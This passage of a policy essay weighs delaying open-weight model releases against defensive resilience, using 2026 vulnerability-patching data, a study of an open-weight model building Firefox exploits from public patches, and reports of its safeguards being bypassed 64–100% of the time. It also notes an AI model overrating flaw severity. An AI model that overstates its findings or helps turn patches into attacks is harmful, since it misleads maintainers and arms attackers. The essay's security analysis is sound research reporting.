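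Researchers need open models too. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that companies offer special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful systems. Vetted access can address part of Foerster's complaint but not Stoica's, because the same companies would do the vetting.

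Governments outside the two leading countries value open weights because nobody can switch off a copy they hold. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that uncritically adopting Chinese open models only replaces one dependency with another. A ministry that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it for as long as it likes, but it could depend on Beijing to allow access to the next version.

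A short delay would preserve most of these benefits. A hospital can protect its records with a model that is several months old, and a national project can build on one. Competition would suffer more, because customers who pay for the best model would have fewer alternatives during the delay. Research on new risks would also suffer more, unless researchers got the weights early.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* raises a different objection, that restriction may move use to settings nobody supervises. People who run a model on their own computers are already unsupervised, so a restriction would not make their use any harder to supervise. The objection is stronger for people who now use open-weight models through an established host, which could detect abuse or help police afterwards. If a ban pushes those customers to an obscure host abroad or to rented chips, the authorities lose the little oversight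 they had. This is a strong objection to banning particular models but a much weaker one to delaying a release, because during a delay the hosted version is still the easiest one to use.

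## What software defenders did with the delay in 2026

A delay helps only if defenders use it. Software security is the best test of whether they do, because Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give software makers a head start. Software makers had four to seven months, depending on which hacking skill is measured, before anyone could download an open-weight model of similar ability.

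### Denial, delay and resilience

Writers on AI misuse disagree about whether delay is a goal or a second-best outcome. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous models away from rogue actors altogether by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into the models. The paper treats rivalry between great powers separately, so these measures have to be judged by how well they stop criminals and terrorists.

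Toner accepts that some people will attempt AI-assisted attacks and that a single one could be catastrophic. She objects to trying to deny a fixed capability forever, which becomes more intrusive and less effective as the cost falls. She would use milder restrictions to lengthen the adaptation buffer, and would improve forecasts of which dangerous abilities are coming. She also suspects that many advocates of denial want less than they seem to. When she presses them, they often favour delaying open releases by a year or two, and worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control as about terrorists.

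In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan prioritize resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They give three signs that a government measure is extraordinary: it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, it burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. A measure that shows more of these signs needs a stronger justification. The June order against Anthropic showed all three, because a cabinet secretary imposed it by letter, before any known attack, on a company and its customers.

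Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders still gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can go badly at first. When worms began spreading across the early internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

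In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues sort defences by when they act. Some discourage people from attempting a harmful use, some stop the attempt from doing harm, and some limit the damage afterwards. Against an extortion gang, the three could be prosecution, a patched server and a good backup. A hospital that can't patch in time may still be able to restore its records.

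These positions overlap more than the rhetoric suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that restricting access may help in the short run, but add that if it gains only a few months, investing in resilience is all the more urgent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would presumably prefer a few months' delay to none. The remaining dispute is whether a few months are enough, and Toner isn't sure. She writes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic or political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even one threat could outpace the defences against it if somebody finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if the operators of critical infrastructure can't change their practices in time.

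### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding flaws was the easy part. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month or so. Several partners were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

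By October the count was far higher. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the total were serious. The figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. The figures count only discoveries, and outsiders can't work out what share the partners have patched, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco don't disclose which fixes to their own products came from Mythos Preview.

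Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published more about its repairs than any other partner. It fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to better models and to Mozilla's improved techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms. Some of the gain would therefore have come without early access.

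Progress is easier to follow in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in this software. The May figures below come from an early version of the dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) copied part of that version to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

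| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share doubled, because between the two dates Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog.

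Recent reports can't explain most of the backlog. Maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were newer than that. But the 90 days for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May ran out in August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, about three-fifths of them would still have been open in November. Some of the backlog is also less alarming than it looks, because Anthropic may miss fixes that nobody announced, and some reports describe harmless or already known bugs.

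VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes even lower, at 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while 629 also includes flaws that maintainers patched but the ledger doesn't mark as fixed. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone.

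VulnCheck's criticism of the findings' quality is better supported. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings that outside security firms reviewed were real, but the firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, and "real" includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Claude also seems to overrate severity. In one analysis VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

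The same company found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the flaws were never very dangerous. The number would also be low if defenders had patched the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project. The number alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why repairs fell behind

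A serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, which becomes hard to manage when hundreds arrive together. Before anyone writes a patch, somebody has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and check whether a fix already exists. Anthropic says this human review limits its pace, and it holds confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

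Others have asked for the unreviewed findings, and by November Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an independent check. The maintainers, who are often unpaid, then have to check the reports themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, wrote in May that hours of work had reduced five "confirmed" findings to one minor flaw. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports curl has published, the project rejected 19, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Since late October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because so many were arriving.

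Companies that repair their own code move faster. Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers in spring 2026, and within three weeks those customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. KIberblick, which runs a small scanning service, says that projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports, and it attributes this to checking every finding before sending it. KIberblick is promoting its own service, and 120 reports are much easier to check than 38,000, but the comparison suggests that open-source projects needed staff at least as much as access to a stronger model.

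Giving partners Mythos Preview early probably still did some good. They found serious flaws in important software, and Mozilla and others fixed many before similar models were available to download. Nobody can say how many attacks this prevented without knowing what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

### From a published fix to a working attack

A fix can also help attackers, who may learn what was wrong by comparing the old code with the new. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Exploiting it used to take scarce expertise. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from eight of 18 Firefox patches. It built eight more from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. The slowest Windows attack took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's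 Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

Less than five months later, a model that anyone could download did something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a study by Epoch AI of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in August. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money. They gave the model only information that was public when each Firefox version came out, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer.

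The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) notes that the model worked without help after the initial instruction. Neither Z.ai nor any other company serving the model blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

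The $1,000 price leaves out much of what an attack would require. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, and its staff know far more about running AI models than a typical petty criminal does. A criminal would also have to get victims to visit the page. The six successes are not fully independent either, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make such attacks harder.

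The researchers also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, but these failed. They don't think this proves Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out days after the study, is an obvious candidate. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. Their study shows that a small actor with $1,000 and some preparation can now attempt work that recently required an expert or access to a restricted model.

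This complicates the case for early access, because Glasswing greatly increased the number of fixes, and every fix that becomes public before users have it may reveal the vulnerability to attackers. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship and shipping them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly. But if a fix is visible for a full week before the update, an attacker who needs one or two days to develop an exploit still has five or six days to use it.

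### How long fixes take to install

Browsers mostly update themselves, but much of the software in hospitals, factories and offices doesn't. Axios reports that most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched. Carelessness is part of the reason, but staff also have to test new versions because they can crash other systems, and many updates mean taking a machine out of service.

The 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* from the telecoms company Verizon estimated that organisations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. The table uses that figure to show roughly when half of organisations would be protected, depending on when a partner found the flaw and how long the patch took to write.

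| Flaw found and reported | Patch takes two weeks | Patch takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 15 June | 30 August |
| 1 July | 8 September | 23 November |

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. This delay was therefore long enough for flaws that partners found in April and patched quickly, but too short for many of those they found in summer. The other half of organisations took even longer. The 55-day figure covers flaws already under attack, which administrators have most reason to fix, so ordinary flaws probably take longer.

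Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw less than a day after it becomes public. Digital Today, drawing on Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, describes attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after a flaw was disclosed. Another program, Marimo, was attacked in under ten hours. The speed of these attacks doesn't show that the attackers used AI.

A longer delay would have let partners and maintainers finish more repairs. It would have done less for an organisation that takes two months to install any patch, because new flaws will keep appearing after the delay ends. Such an organisation gains more from measures that don't depend on a particular patch, such as the multi-factor authentication, safer default settings and thorough logs that Anthropic recommends. A well-staffed company can put these in place within months. Schools, small hospitals and local governments often lack the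 staff to do this, or to fix the additional problems a scanner finds.

### Open-weight models in real attacks

Evidence that attackers can use open-weight models is much stronger than evidence that they have. The clearest report so far comes from the security company Dream. According to Axios, its researchers found in August 2026 that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools and carry out a task in steps. The program can be open-source while the model behind it is hosted, so the attackers may not have run an open-weight model.

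Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also reports signs of interest. It quotes a consultant at GuidePoint Security who had seen people on Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to get past GLM-5.2's safeguards. Some had reportedly got the model to explain how to bypass them. Forum users exaggerate, and such posts don't show who went on to attack anyone.

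In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. The researchers conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had predicted such a release, but the safeguards didn't stop Epoch AI's researchers either.

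The small number of recorded cases is only weak reassurance. A company that hosts a model can search its own logs for misuse and publish what it finds. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own or rented machines, investigators usually see only the attack, and an attack that AI helped to plan may look like any other. The strongest open-weight models had also been available for only a few months by December 2026.

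Defenders' use of these models is easier to document because defenders discuss it openly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during its breach in the summer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, but it can do so only where someone has installed it.

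### Defences that take longer than months

Once a software company has written a patch, it can send it to millions of machines in a day at almost no cost. Few other defences spread so easily. A power company, for example, may run control equipment for decades and be unable to shut it down for every update, so replacing the weakest parts takes years of planning and investment.

Defending against engineered pathogens is even harder. A model that finds a weakness in a browser can help repair it the same afternoon, but nobody can repair the human immune system that way. The first Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, and they still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first authorisation. Factories then needed many more months to supply the world. Toner suggests preparing with vaccines and antivirals that work against whole families of viruses,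 stockpiles of protective equipment and better systems for detecting outbreaks. Stockpiles could grow substantially within a year if governments paid for them, but a universal flu vaccine may take many years, and the research may fail.

A lag of about half a year is therefore far too short for most biological defences, so work on them has to begin before a dangerous capability appears. The difficulty of laboratory work may give defenders more time, though nobody knows how much. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

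The main exception is DNA order screening, which suppliers can improve with a software update. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend it too, along with tracking access to dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to test the controls for gaps. They blame slow progress on governments, which can restrict an AI company with just an order from the executive but have to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies to build resilience.
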